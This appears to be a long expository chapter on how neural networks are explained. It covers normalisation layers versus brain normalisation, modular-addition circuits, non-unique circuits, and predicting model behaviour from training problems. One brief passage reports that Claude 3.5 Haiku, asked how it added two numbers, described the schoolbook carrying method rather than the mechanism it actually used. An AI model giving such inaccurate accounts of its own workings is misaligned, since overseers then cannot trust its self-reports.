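Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the list from each activation and divides by the standard deviation:

*y*<sub>i</sub> = γ<sub>i</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub> − μ) / √(*v* + ε) + β<sub>i</sub>

Here μ is the mean of the list and *v* is its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Training sets γ and β, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Many recent language models, including the Llama family, use a simpler version called RMS normalisation (for "root mean square"), which skips the subtraction:

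*y*<sub>i</sub> = γ<sub>i</sub>*x*<sub>i</sub> / √(mean of *x*² + ε)

Suppose the list has four activations, 2, 4, 6 and 8. The mean and variance are both 5. Leaving aside the learned constants, layer normalisation turns the last activation into 3/√5, or about 1.34. If all four activations are ten times larger, the result is still about 1.34.

*Normalizing the Normalizers* (Ren, Liao and colleagues, 2016) gives one formula for both these layers and the brain model. Each unit subtracts the average of a pool of activations, then divides by √(σ² + *m*), where *m* is the average square of the centred activations in a pool. In the brain model, the pool is a neighbourhood of units and σ can be well above zero. In layer normalisation, the pool is the whole layer and σ is zero, apart from the tiny ε.

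If the constant σ² were 20 in the example, the last activation would become 0.60 for the original list and 1.32 for the larger one. The response would still carry some information about the strength of the input, as a simple cell's response does at low contrast. Layer normalisation discards that information. Ren and colleagues found that restoring the constant, together with a penalty on large activations, made image-classification networks more accurate.

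Their formula also covers batch normalisation, an older method common in image networks, which divides by the spread of a unit's activations across many training examples. After training, the network divides by a stored value for this spread, which stays fixed whatever the other units are doing. An experimenter would therefore not find the suppression that neuroscientists see in simple cells, even though engineers call the layer "normalisation".

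Brains and transformers also seem to divide for different reasons. Neuroscientists usually point to benefits such as removing redundancy, whereas engineers added normalisation layers because they make deep networks faster and more stable to train. Engineers then copied the layers from one successful model to the next, which is enough to explain why so many language models have them. So the resemblance between a simple cell and a normalisation layer is no evidence that the two solve the same problem.

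### Squashing instead of dividing

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, studied layer normalisation in three trained transformers, one each for images, speech and image generation. They plotted each activation after normalisation against its value before. The points for each token lie on a straight line, because the layer subtracts the same mean from all the token's activations and divides them by the same standard deviation. Tokens with more extreme activations have a larger standard deviation and therefore a flatter line. In the deeper layers, the lines together form an S-shaped curve. About 99 per cent of the points lie in its nearly straight middle, and the layer squashes the remaining, more extreme values towards them.

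Zhu and colleagues replaced the layers with a function of this shape, which they call Dynamic Tanh, or DyT:

*y*<sub>i</sub> = γ<sub>i</sub> tanh(α*x*<sub>i</sub>) + β<sub>i</sub>

The function tanh is almost a straight line near zero and flattens at −1 and 1. Training sets α, which determines how large an activation must be before the curve flattens. Each output depends on only one activation, so there is no pool.

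Llama models of four sizes, from 7 billion to 70 billion weights, performed almost equally well whether trained with RMS normalisation or DyT. The smallest model's loss, an average penalty for giving a low probability to the token that actually comes next, was 1.59 with normalisation and 1.60 with DyT. The largest model's loss was 1.45 with either method. Average scores on 15 language tasks were the same to three decimal places at every size. A vision transformer classified 82.3 per cent of images correctly with layer normalisation and 82.5 per cent with DyT. The largest of three image generators did slightly worse with DyT. The language models needed careful tuning of α's starting value, and preliminary attempts to replace batch normalisation in older image networks were unsuccessful.

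When Zhu and colleagues kept α but removed the tanh, training collapsed. One vision model reached 61 per cent accuracy before it diverged. A transformer trained in this way therefore seems to need some limit on extreme activations, but the limit doesn't have to depend on a pool.

We can tell the two operations apart by changing one activation and watching another. With activations (3, 1, 1, 1), RMS normalisation turns the first into 3/√3, or 1.73. Raising the second activation to 5 makes the divisor 3, so the first falls to 1. This drop is the counterpart of cross-orientation suppression. With DyT and an α of 0.2, the first activation becomes 0.54 whether the second is 1 or 5.

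Some of the resemblance between the two is mathematical. If we vary one activation *x* in a list of *n* and hold the others fixed, RMS normalisation gives *x*/√((*x*² + *S*)/*n*), where *S* is the sum of the squares of the others, and this is also an S-shaped curve. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives DyT from RMS normalisation by decoupling the activations in a similar way, and reports that a related function is closer than DyT to normalisation in how it treats outliers. The decoupling removes the influence of the other units, which is what made normalisation interesting to neuroscientists.

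Zhu and colleagues deny that DyT is a normalisation layer, and they are right. They found that α stayed close to the inverse of the activations' standard deviation during training, so DyT does adapt to the typical scale of its input. But α is learned in training and is the same for all tokens, whereas a normalisation layer recalculates its divisor for every token. "Squashing extreme activations" better describes what the two kinds of model share, and under that description they use two mechanisms for one operation. Only the model with normalisation layers divides by the activity of a pool.

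Division also does not appear to be the best way to squash. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reports that another function without a pool, based on the cumulative form of the bell curve, outperforms both kinds of normalisation and DyT on images, speech and DNA sequences. It attributes most of the gain to better generalisation rather than a closer fit to the training data.

### Removing the division after training

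A model might need normalisation during training but have little use for it afterwards. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested this on GPT-2, a family of OpenAI language models with 124 million to 1.5 billion weights. They replaced the standard deviation in each normalisation layer with a fixed number, its average over a batch of text. Making all these replacements at once ruined the model, so they made them one at a time and trained the model briefly after each. They also penalised the model if the spread of its activations varied much between tokens.

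For comparison, they gave other copies of each model the same amount of extra training without removing anything. The table shows the losses on the kind of text used in that training.

| Model | Division kept | Division removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

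A difference of 0.025 means the model typically gives the correct next token about 2.5 per cent less probability. More training did not close the gap. Baroni and colleagues conclude that normalisation can't play a substantial role in language modelling, at least in models of this kind.

The result for the largest model, GPT-2 XL, was very different on The Pile, a broader collection of text. The original model had an average loss of 2.44 and the version without division had an average loss of 130.22, but their median losses were close, at 1.01 and 1.09. Three samples out of 10,000 caused nearly all of the difference in the averages. They contained control characters, tabs or combinations of tokens that were missing from the text used for the extra training, and the loss on some individual tokens was in the hundreds of thousands or higher.

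The formula suggests why. Layer normalisation gives the final list of activations a fixed overall size before the learned constants apply, so the model's scores for possible next tokens can't grow without limit. The modified model lacks this guarantee, but probably doesn't need it on ordinary text, because it has learned to keep its lists of activations at similar sizes. For instance, the first token of a text has activations several times larger than the rest in the models with normalisation, but this difference largely disappears in the modified GPT-2 Medium. An unfamiliar character can disrupt this learned behaviour, and the modified model has no normalisation step to bring the activations back into range.

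The modified models are easier to analyse in one respect. Researchers often treat the final divisor as a constant when they estimate a component's direct contribution to the output. For the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, which move information between tokens, these estimates were off by an average of about 49 per cent of the true effect. In the version without division, they were exact. But an exact account of the modified model may not apply to the original, and Baroni and colleagues advise caution in using the modified model as a proxy.

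### Neurons that adjust confidence

The models also change internally in a way that the small average loss doesn't show. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) had studied certain units in the last layer of several models, including GPT-2 and a Llama model with 7 billion weights. These units have large outgoing weights but contribute almost nothing directly to any token's score.

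They work through the final normalisation layer. Suppose the last list of activations is (3, 1, 0), where the first two numbers are the scores for two possible next words and the third is not used as a score. RMS normalisation divides the list by √(10/3), or 1.83, which gives scores of 1.64 and 0.55. The usual formula for turning scores into probabilities gives the first word 75 per cent. Now suppose a unit adds 6 to the third position. The divisor rises to 3.92 and the scores shrink to 0.77 and 0.26. The first word is still the more likely one, but its probability falls to 62 per cent.

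To check whether real units act in this way, Stolfo and colleagues fixed a unit's activation at its average and measured the change in loss, then repeated this with the normalisation divisor frozen. Freezing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen units in GPT-2 Small, but for the six units they suspected, it removed much of the change in loss, and in some cases nearly all of it.

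In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues found the same three leading confidence neurons before and after they removed the division. Fixing these neurons at their average raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the modified one, because the neurons cannot influence the scores when the divisor is fixed. The modified model was also overconfident. The average entropy of its predictions, a measure of how widely they spread probability over the possible tokens, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Baroni and colleagues doubt that the neurons account for the whole change.

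So a division that engineers introduced to make training stable acquired a second, unplanned function during training. DyT would not support this mechanism, because a large number in an ignored position has no effect on the others. A Llama model trained with DyT must control its confidence by some other means, even though its loss is almost identical. The description "the model squashes extreme activations" is true of both versions and explains why both can train, but it does not predict how changing these neurons would affect each version, and the effects differ.

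### Two ways to add on a circle

Unlike normalisation layers, which people designed, the mechanisms that networks use for addition modulo a prime come from training. In addition modulo 7, counting starts again from 0 after 6, so 5 + 4 gives 2. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, recount how Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 how a small transformer had learned to add modulo the prime 113.

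The network places each number on a circle. For a prime *p*, the number *n* sits at an angle of 2π*kn*/*p*, where *k* is a whole number that determines how quickly the position moves round the circle. The network combines the sines and cosines of the two inputs, using identities such as

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

to find the angle of their sum. Each possible answer *c* then receives a score of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*), which is highest when *c* is correct. The table shows the scores for 5 + 4 modulo 7.

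| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle with *k* = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Circle with *k* = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The correct answer scores 0.38 higher than the closest wrong answer with one circle and 1.60 higher with two, because the closest wrong answers differ between circles. The extra circles matter more for larger primes. Modulo 113, the correct answer's margin on the slowest circle is less than 0.002, so a little noise could cause an error. Nanda's network used a handful of circles at different speeds.

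Ziqian Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that other networks solve the same task differently. They called Nanda's method the clock and the alternative the pizza. In the pizza algorithm, the network takes the midpoint of the two inputs' positions, which only requires addition. The midpoint lies in a direction determined by *a* + *b*, but its distance from the centre depends on how far apart the inputs are. After further steps, the score for each answer is

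|cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*)| × cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

The second factor is the clock's score. The first makes the correct answer's lead smaller for some pairs than for others. Both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 give 2 modulo 7, and on the circle with *k* = 1 the clock gives the correct answer a lead of 0.38 for either pair. The pizza gives a lead of 0.34 for 5 + 4 but only 0.08 for 6 + 3, because 6 and 3 lie almost opposite each other and their midpoint is near the centre. On the circle with *k* = 2, the pizza's lead is larger for 6 + 3 than for 5 + 4. The pizza therefore also needs several circles, partly to make up for the pairs on which each circle gives only a small lead.

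Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to a network's settings or starting weights could determine which algorithm it learned from the same training examples. Some networks ran the clock and the pizza in parallel, and others used more complicated procedures. An interchange intervention can distinguish a clock from a pizza. Copying a clock's internal state from the run on 6 + 3 into the run on 5 + 4 leaves the scores unchanged, because the sum is the same. In a pizza, the same intervention reduces the correct answer's lead over the other answers to the smaller lead it has on 6 + 3.

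In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Gavin McCracken and colleagues claim that this variety is less deep than it looks, because clocks, pizzas and deeper networks all carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that we can identify any number from 0 to 14 by its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. A remainder of 2 after division by 3 leaves five candidates, and a remainder of 4 after division by 5 then leaves only 14. A prime modulus has no smaller factors to divide by, but a circle can narrow the candidates in a similar way by grouping numbers that land close together. Each circle rules out many answers, and combining a few circles leaves only one.

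This claim about what the networks have in common predicts that the number of circles a deep network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues report experiments that confirm this. It also explains why networks with different internal steps all use several circles, which separate accounts of the clock and the pizza would leave as a coincidence. But it doesn't predict that 6 + 3 will have a smaller lead than 5 + 4 in some networks. Zhong and McCracken disagree about whether to count one algorithm or several, and I see nothing that would settle this except which what-if questions one wants to answer.

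Large language models use related methods. Queloz and Beckmann describe work by Feucht and colleagues (2026) on Llama-3.1-8B, which adds by placing numbers on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 numbers. On the circle of 5, the number 14 has the same position as 4, 9 and 19, but on the circle of 20 all four have different positions. This might help to explain why Sutter and colleagues found no sign that the model uses a carried digit, because adding angles requires no carrying. The model uses the same 28 units for addition and for calculations with months. To find the month eight months after June, the model computes 8 + 6 = 14, and later layers convert this to February.

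Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59 by combining two pathways. One approximates the sum as near 92, and the other computes its last digit, 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it did this, the model outputs a description of the method taught in schools, with a carried one. That method also performs addition, but it is not the mechanism the model used.

### Several circuits in one network

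The examples so far compared different networks, or one network before and after a change. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) asked whether even a single network has a unique mechanistic explanation. They trained networks on simple logical tasks, such as reporting whether exactly one of two inputs is on, and kept the networks small enough to list every candidate circuit and interpretation. More than one circuit could reproduce a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have more than one interpretation. When they instead started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network, several algorithms passed the tests, and one algorithm could match different parts of the network.

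The edge network shows how this happens. If each pixel is either 0 or 1, |*a* − *b*| is 1 when exactly one pixel is bright. Suppose training produces two copies of L and two of R, and the output unit signals an edge whenever their sum is above zero. The network still works with any subset of these units that includes at least one L and one R. There are three ways to choose the Ls and three ways to choose the Rs, so nine circuits give the right answer for every input. Four of them have just one unit of each kind, so there is no unique smallest circuit.

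Each circuit can also be interpreted in more than one way. L is active only for (1, 0), and R only for (0, 1), so they are never active together. The output unit could be computing whether L or R is active, or whether exactly one kind is active. Both interpretations fit all four inputs, so this network of five units has at least 18 explanations. Only an intervention that made L and R active together could distinguish the two interpretations, and its result would support the first.

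Redundancy like this also occurs in language models. Queloz and Beckmann describe a study by Chen and colleagues (2026), who searched GPT-2 for small sets of connections that could sustain its performance on a task with all other connections masked. They repeated the search twenty times, penalising the reuse of connections, and found several circuits with little overlap. Three connections seemed at first to form a common core, but the researchers could exclude any one of them and still find a circuit that worked.

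This result is strong evidence that several sufficient circuits exist, but weaker evidence about what GPT-2 does when nothing is masked. A search that penalises reuse will favour variety, and masking most of a network may bring out abilities that play little part in its ordinary operation. However, other experiments show that redundant parts can take over. When GPT-2 Small continues "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", certain attention heads copy the name "Mary" to the output. If researchers suppress one of these heads, backup heads in later layers compensate.

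Queloz and Beckmann warn against what they call the localisation fallacy. Someone who finds a sound circuit for a task, and later sees the model perform the task without it, may conclude that the model is now relying on something unsound, when another sound circuit may be at work. One can also make the reverse mistake of assuming that verifying one circuit verifies the others that might produce the same answer.

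Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if existing explanations let us predict and control the network. That seems right for the nine edge circuits, at least while the network is intact. But two explanations that predict equally well on one set of inputs may make different predictions on another.

### How far the shared description reaches

Addition modulo 113 has only 12,769 possible pairs of inputs, and a computer can check all of them quickly. If a clock and a pizza both pass, each adds modulo 113 on every possible input, so knowing the operation is enough to predict what the intact networks will answer. The mechanism still matters for predicting the effects of damage. In the example with 7, removing the second circle from a pizza leaves 6 + 3 with a much smaller lead than 5 + 4, while a clock's leads remain equal.

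An incomplete check can mislead, as the same task shows. Nanda's network, like others trained on modular addition, first memorised its training examples and only later developed the circles. The memorising network and the later one gave the same answers on those examples, so both seemed to add. They gave different answers on pairs left out of training, where memorising was no help. The description "adds" was true of both networks only on the training examples, and whether it held for other pairs depended on the mechanism.

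Nobody can check every text that a language model might receive, so two models that perform alike on the texts we check may differ on others. The two versions of GPT-2 XL had almost the same losses on familiar text but differed on the three samples from The Pile. Queloz and Beckmann report that a version of GPT-2 trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative did so reliably by using the names of actors, which happened to go with good or bad reviews in the data. Swapping in a different actor often reversed its classification. A classifier that used the opinions in the review could have earned the same score, and we would have described both as detecting sentiment.

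Multiple realisation therefore supports a computational explanation of what the networks have in common, but only for inputs on which we have reason to think they perform the same operation. Theory sometimes lets us extend the explanation to other inputs. For example, the formula for layer normalisation limits a model's scores on any input. Otherwise, we need to test the networks on the new inputs or know something about the mechanism.

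Knowing the mechanism can also correct the opposite error, rejecting a description because it fails on some inputs. Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to predict the turns of taxis in Manhattan. It almost always produced legal turns but did badly when they forced it to make frequent detours. They concluded that it had not recovered the true street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas later found an accurate map in its activations. On the difficult routes, the network represented the taxi's position on this map too weakly, and a wrong intersection sometimes became active instead.

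## Explaining a network by the problem it was trained to solve

A transformer that predicts taxi turns probably learned a map of Manhattan because the streets determine which turns a taxi can make. This explanation is based on the problem the network was trained to solve, and we could have given it before anyone found the map in the activations. Biologists reason similarly about animals. Clark's nutcracker buries thousands of seeds and retrieves them months later, so it should remember places better than the scrub jay, a related bird that relies much less on buried food. Balda and Kamil tested the two species in 1989 and found that the nutcracker does. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) use this example to argue that researchers should study language models by starting from the problem they were trained to solve.

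### From a problem to a prediction

The method has four steps, and each makes an assumption.

1. State the problem. The psychologist John Anderson divided it into a goal, an environment and the computational limits of the system. For a network, these are the training task, the training data and the architecture. This step assumes that the researcher has not left out an important part of the training.
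2. Derive the ideal solution. This assumes that the problem has one best solution, or at least that the researcher has thought of all the good ones.
3. Predict the behaviour. This assumes that training came close to the ideal, or that we know in which way it fell short.
4. Test the prediction. This assumes that the researcher did not use the same behaviour to choose the problem.

Suppose we train a network to predict the colour of the next ball drawn from an urn of red and white balls. Each sequence comes from a new urn, and every proportion of red is equally likely. After *r* reds in *n* draws, the ideal probability of red is (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so three reds and a white give 4/6, or 0.67. If the network outputs 0.67, we have explained its answer without knowing how the network calculates it.

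If the network outputs 0.74 instead, we could conclude that training fell short, or we could change our assumption about which problem it was trained to solve. If most urns were nearly all red or nearly all white, the ideal answer would be close to the observed proportion of 0.75. Someone who sees the output first can nearly always find a problem that makes it ideal. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised evolutionary explanations on similar grounds in 1979, and the objection also applies to explaining normalisation by efficient coding. We can address it by checking the training data, which is easier for a network than for a brain because somebody chose the network's data.

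### Errors that follow the probability of the text

McCoy and colleagues defined a language model's problem as predicting the next word of Internet text with a neural network. They left out the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions because it is much shorter. They predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of equal difficulty, and worse when the correct answer is improbable text. They expected the probability of the input to matter too, but less.

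The argument about answers uses Bayes' rule. The probability of an output given an input is proportional to

P(input | output) × P(output)

When a model decodes a cipher, the first factor is how well a candidate sentence fits the coded message, and the second is how common the sentence is in text. Suppose a model's imperfect grasp of the cipher favours the right sentence over a wrong one by 10 to 1. If the right sentence is also five times as common, the model favours it by 50 to 1. If it is a hundred times rarer, the model favours the wrong one by 10 to 1. A perfect decoder would give the wrong sentence no chance, however common it was. Explaining the errors therefore requires both the ideal solution and an assumption about how networks fall short of it. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's behaviour should look as if the model calculated the two factors, not that it actually does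 so.

"Embers of Autoregression" reports tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models that were current in 2023, on eleven tasks. One was decoding messages in which every letter had been moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is common in online forums, where it is used to hide spoilers. With this shift, GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, but 13 per cent when it was a shuffled, improbable one. It also decoded 82 per cent of messages with a shift of 1 and 76 per cent with a shift of 3, which Julius Caesar used. It decoded only 2 per cent with a shift of 2, though a person who could decode shifts of 1 and 3 would almost certainly manage 2 as well.

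To check whether the rare tasks are simply harder, McCoy and colleagues compared two kinds of sorting and counted how often each order is mentioned in C4, a large collection of web text.

| Task | Mentions of the order in C4 | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Words in alphabetical order | 95,942 | 80% |
| Words in reverse alphabetical order | 629 | 32% |
| Numbers in ascending order | 21,562 | 82% |
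| Numbers in descending order | 31,378 | 80% |

Reversing the order hurt accuracy only where the reversed order was rare, so reversal itself is not the difficulty.

The results may also have little to do with predicting the next word, since almost any system that improves with practice will do better on common tasks, whatever its objective. The prediction about inputs and outputs is more specific. A rare output should lower accuracy whenever the model is unsure of the answer, but a rare input should do so only when the model needs experience with that particular text. When GPT-4 was asked to encode sentences by shifting each letter 13 places, its accuracy was 21 per cent for probable inputs and 11 per cent for improbable ones. This gap was smaller than the one for outputs, and GPT-3.5 showed no significant effect of input probability.

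One result did not fit, because GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, which is by far the most common shift in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have contained more descriptions of ciphers, and fewer forum posts, than C4 does. That is possible, but it changes the description of the training problem after the result was known, and outsiders can't check it because OpenAI has not published the training data.

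In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the GPT-4 tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason through problems in steps. Most of the gaps between common and rare tasks disappeared. GPT-4 had formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 76 per cent accuracy and from the second letters with 3 per cent, while o1-preview scored 100 and 99.9 per cent. However, o1-preview still used far more reasoning tokens on the second letters. A gap also reappeared when the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that began with *i*. Accuracy still depended on the probability of the answer. On the cipher, it ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable sentences to 92 per cent for the most probable.

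McCoy and colleagues count both the gains and the remaining gaps in favour of their approach. They attribute the gains to training on reasoning, and the gaps to the training on next-word prediction that o1 probably also received. But no one outside OpenAI knew how much of each kind of training the model had received, so almost any combination of gains and gaps would have fitted their explanation. The results would have seriously undermined it only if o1-preview had done better on improbable answers than on probable ones.

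These studies also compare tasks that happen to differ in frequency, without changing the frequency experimentally. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) describes an experiment in which examples of chosen tasks were added to language models' training text at controlled rates. Larger models learned the rare tasks, but smaller ones did not. This is better evidence that frequency causes the difference between tasks. It also shows that the training text alone does not determine which tasks a model learns, because models of different sizes learned different tasks from the same text.

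Familiar content still affected language models in 2026. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) reports a test that kept the questions the same but changed the facts in a database to contradict what models would have learned in training. Models often did well when they only had to read one cell, but much worse when they had to combine tables. The gap was smaller for stronger models but did not disappear. We would expect this if familiarity matters most when a model is unsure, although a familiar fact is not quite the same as a probable sentence. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes a more direct way to measure a model's expectations about ciphers, which is to give it random letters and ask for the shift. Since no shift fits random letters better than another, any consistent preference must come from the model.

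### Predicting a network through its training

Nobody can write down the process that generates Internet text, so McCoy and colleagues had to estimate probabilities from samples and could predict only which tasks would be harder. Researchers can make exact predictions when they design the process that generates the data. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained small transformers on three problems of this kind: predicting draws from urns, fitting straight lines to noisy numbers, and labelling items from examples. In each case the network had to infer from the current sequence which task it faced, which is called in-context learning.

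If training uses only two of the urns, one 90 per cent red and the other 20 per cent red, there are two candidates for the ideal solution. A memorising predictor treats each sequence as coming from one of the two training urns and works out which is more likely. A generalising predictor allows for any proportion of red. After three reds and a white, the memorising predictor assigns a probability of about 0.92 to the redder urn, and so gives the next draw a 0.84 probability of being red. The generalising predictor gives 0.67, as before. If both are then tested on a new urn that is half red, the generalising predictor's estimate will approach 0.5 after enough draws. The memorising predictor will assign nearly all its probability to the 20 per cent urn, so its estimate will approach 0.2.

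On the training data, memorising is better. Yet earlier researchers had found that transformers often generalise, particularly when training includes many tasks, and that some generalise for a while and then stop. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this by adding two limits on the learner. Networks prefer simple solutions, and extra data teach them less and less. Their formula for the log odds of memorising over generalising is

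η = γ*N*<sup>1−α</sup>Δ*L* − Δ*K*

*N* is the number of training steps and Δ*L* is how much better the memorising predictor does on the training data. Δ*K* is a penalty for its greater complexity, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. A constant β, fitted like γ and α, sets how steeply the penalty rises with complexity. The network's predicted output is an average of the two predictors' outputs, weighted by these odds.

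For example, if γ is 1, α is 0.5, Δ*L* is 0.1 and Δ*K* is 10, then after 2,500 steps η is 5 − 10, or −5, and memorising gets less than 1 per cent of the weight. After 10,000 steps the two predictors have equal weight, and after 40,000 memorising has nearly all of it. If the training set has enough extra urns to double the penalty Δ*K* to 20, the predictors reach equal weight after 40,000 steps, which is four times as long.

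The formula closely matched real networks. For the straight-line problem, it accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in their outputs. For the urns, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs was 0.97, and for labelling, predictions and outputs agreed at a rate of 0.92. These figures are averages over 72 sets of results, covering different network widths, sequence lengths and numbers of dimensions.

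Wurgaft and colleagues stress that they did not look at the weights, but they did fit α, β and γ to the networks' own predictions under some training conditions. They also chose the two candidate predictors partly because earlier studies had seen networks behave like them, so part of the fit is after the fact. However, three constants are few for eleven training runs, and the formula also worked under conditions not used for fitting. It correctly predicted that the time before a network switches to memorising grows faster than the number of tasks. It also correctly implied that networks trained on very many tasks still drift slowly towards memorising, which contradicted an earlier claim by Allan Raventós and colleagues.

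The constants are less well explained. Wider networks memorised more, and their fitted β was lower. Calling this a weaker preference for simplicity only names the result unless someone can predict β for a new width before training the network. Wurgaft and colleagues found that β falls exponentially with width, which might make such a prediction possible. They consider their assumption about how compressed size relates to complexity inside a transformer a crucial limitation.

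Different problems can predict the same behaviour in these networks. Raventós and colleagues called the generalising solution "non-Bayesian" because it is not ideal for the tasks in the training data. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that it is ideal for the wider range of tasks from which the training tasks came, and can be ideal even for the training data if a preference for simplicity counts as part of the problem. Both descriptions are correct, but calling the network ideal tells us little if we can choose the problem freely. The useful claim is that one fixed set of assumptions predicts when the network will generalise and when it will stop.

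Training also need not follow the ideal path. Wurgaft and colleagues found that, with many tasks, the last switches to memorising departed from the formula's predictions. Gradually lowering the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, brought networks closer to the ideal, but they think this effect wore off late in training. The learning rate is not part of the problem the network was trained to solve. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a more awkward case, in which the task had two obvious solutions, one based on memory and one based on the examples in the current sequence. The network ended up with an unexpected mixture of the two. Learning from the examples appeared during training and later faded, and the study suggests that it emerged because the two strategies partly helped each other. A researcher who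 considered only the two pure solutions would have missed the one the network finally used.

### Deriving what a network should represent

The urn studies predict a network's outputs, but many different internal computations could produce the same outputs. Some problems also require any good solution to keep track of particular information. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) derived the arrangement of a transformer's internal states from the process that generated its training data.

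One of their examples is a source that repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a random digit. The source is always in one of three hidden states, about to emit the 0, the 1 or the R. An observer who joins at an unknown point can only assign probabilities to these states, and the list of probabilities is the observer's belief state. It starts at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Each new digit rules out some possibilities and changes the odds of others:

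| Digits seen so far | Probability that 0, 1 or R comes next in the pattern | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Chance that the next two digits are 00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

All three observers make the same prediction about the next digit, but they should make different predictions about later digits. So a network that predicts well over a whole sequence needs to distinguish situations that lead to the same next-token prediction.

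For their main test, Shai and colleagues used a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one hidden state. Plotting the belief states for every possible sequence produces a fractal. They trained a transformer on sequences from the source and used linear regression to look for the triangle in its final vector of 64 activations. They found a plane in those activations that closely reproduced the fractal.

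Regression can impose a pattern on data, as discussed earlier for flexible mappings, so Shai and colleagues ran several controls. A regression fitted to 20 per cent of the sequences still reproduced the pattern for the other 80 per cent. When they shuffled which belief went with which sequence, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle. The pattern also emerged gradually during training, so it did not come from the architecture alone.

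They then tested whether the network represents beliefs about the source or only the probabilities of the next token, which are all that training rewards directly. Their second source emits two random binary digits, followed by a third that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1. The first digit doesn't help predict the second, but the network has to remember it to predict the third. In the trained network, distances between internal states matched distances between belief states well (*R*² = 0.95) and distances between next-token predictions poorly (*R*² = 0.31).

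In this case, Shai and colleagues could recover all the belief states only by combining activations from every layer. This makes sense because the final layer has to produce just the next token. The theory predicts that a network will represent the beliefs but doesn't specify where. A regression shows that the activations contain the beliefs, but not how the network builds them or whether later layers use them.

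### Where the architecture bends the ideal

The ideal observer in the table updates its belief one digit at a time, because what a digit implies depends on the belief before it. A transformer's attention heads instead add up contributions from all the earlier tokens at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied how this limitation affects the ideal solution.

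The simplest way to form a belief by addition is to start from the initial probabilities and add a correction for each token, calculated as though the other tokens were unknown. For the pattern 0, 1, R, the three states start with probabilities of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Suppose the last two digits were 1 and then 0. Knowing only the 1 would change the probabilities to (2/3, 1/3, 0), a correction of (+1/3, 0, −1/3). Knowing only the 0 would change them to (1/3, 2/3, 0), a correction of (0, +1/3, −1/3). Adding both corrections to the initial probabilities gives (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), whereas the correct belief is (1/2, 1/2, 0). The sum ranks the states correctly, but it must be transformed because probabilities can't be negative.

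Piotrowski and colleagues trained single-layer transformers on Mess3 and found both stages. Immediately after attention, the activations formed a fractal that differed from the ideal one and resembled the sum of separate corrections. The next part of the layer, which processes each position separately, then stretched and compressed this fractal into the ideal one.

They also predicted how strongly the heads should attend to earlier tokens. In Mess3, *x* is the probability of moving to each of the other two states at every step, and a token's influence is multiplied by 1 − 3*x* at each step. When *x* is 0.15, this factor is 0.55, so tokens one, two and three steps back should have weights in the ratio 0.55 to 0.30 to 0.17. The trained attention weights followed this decay closely.

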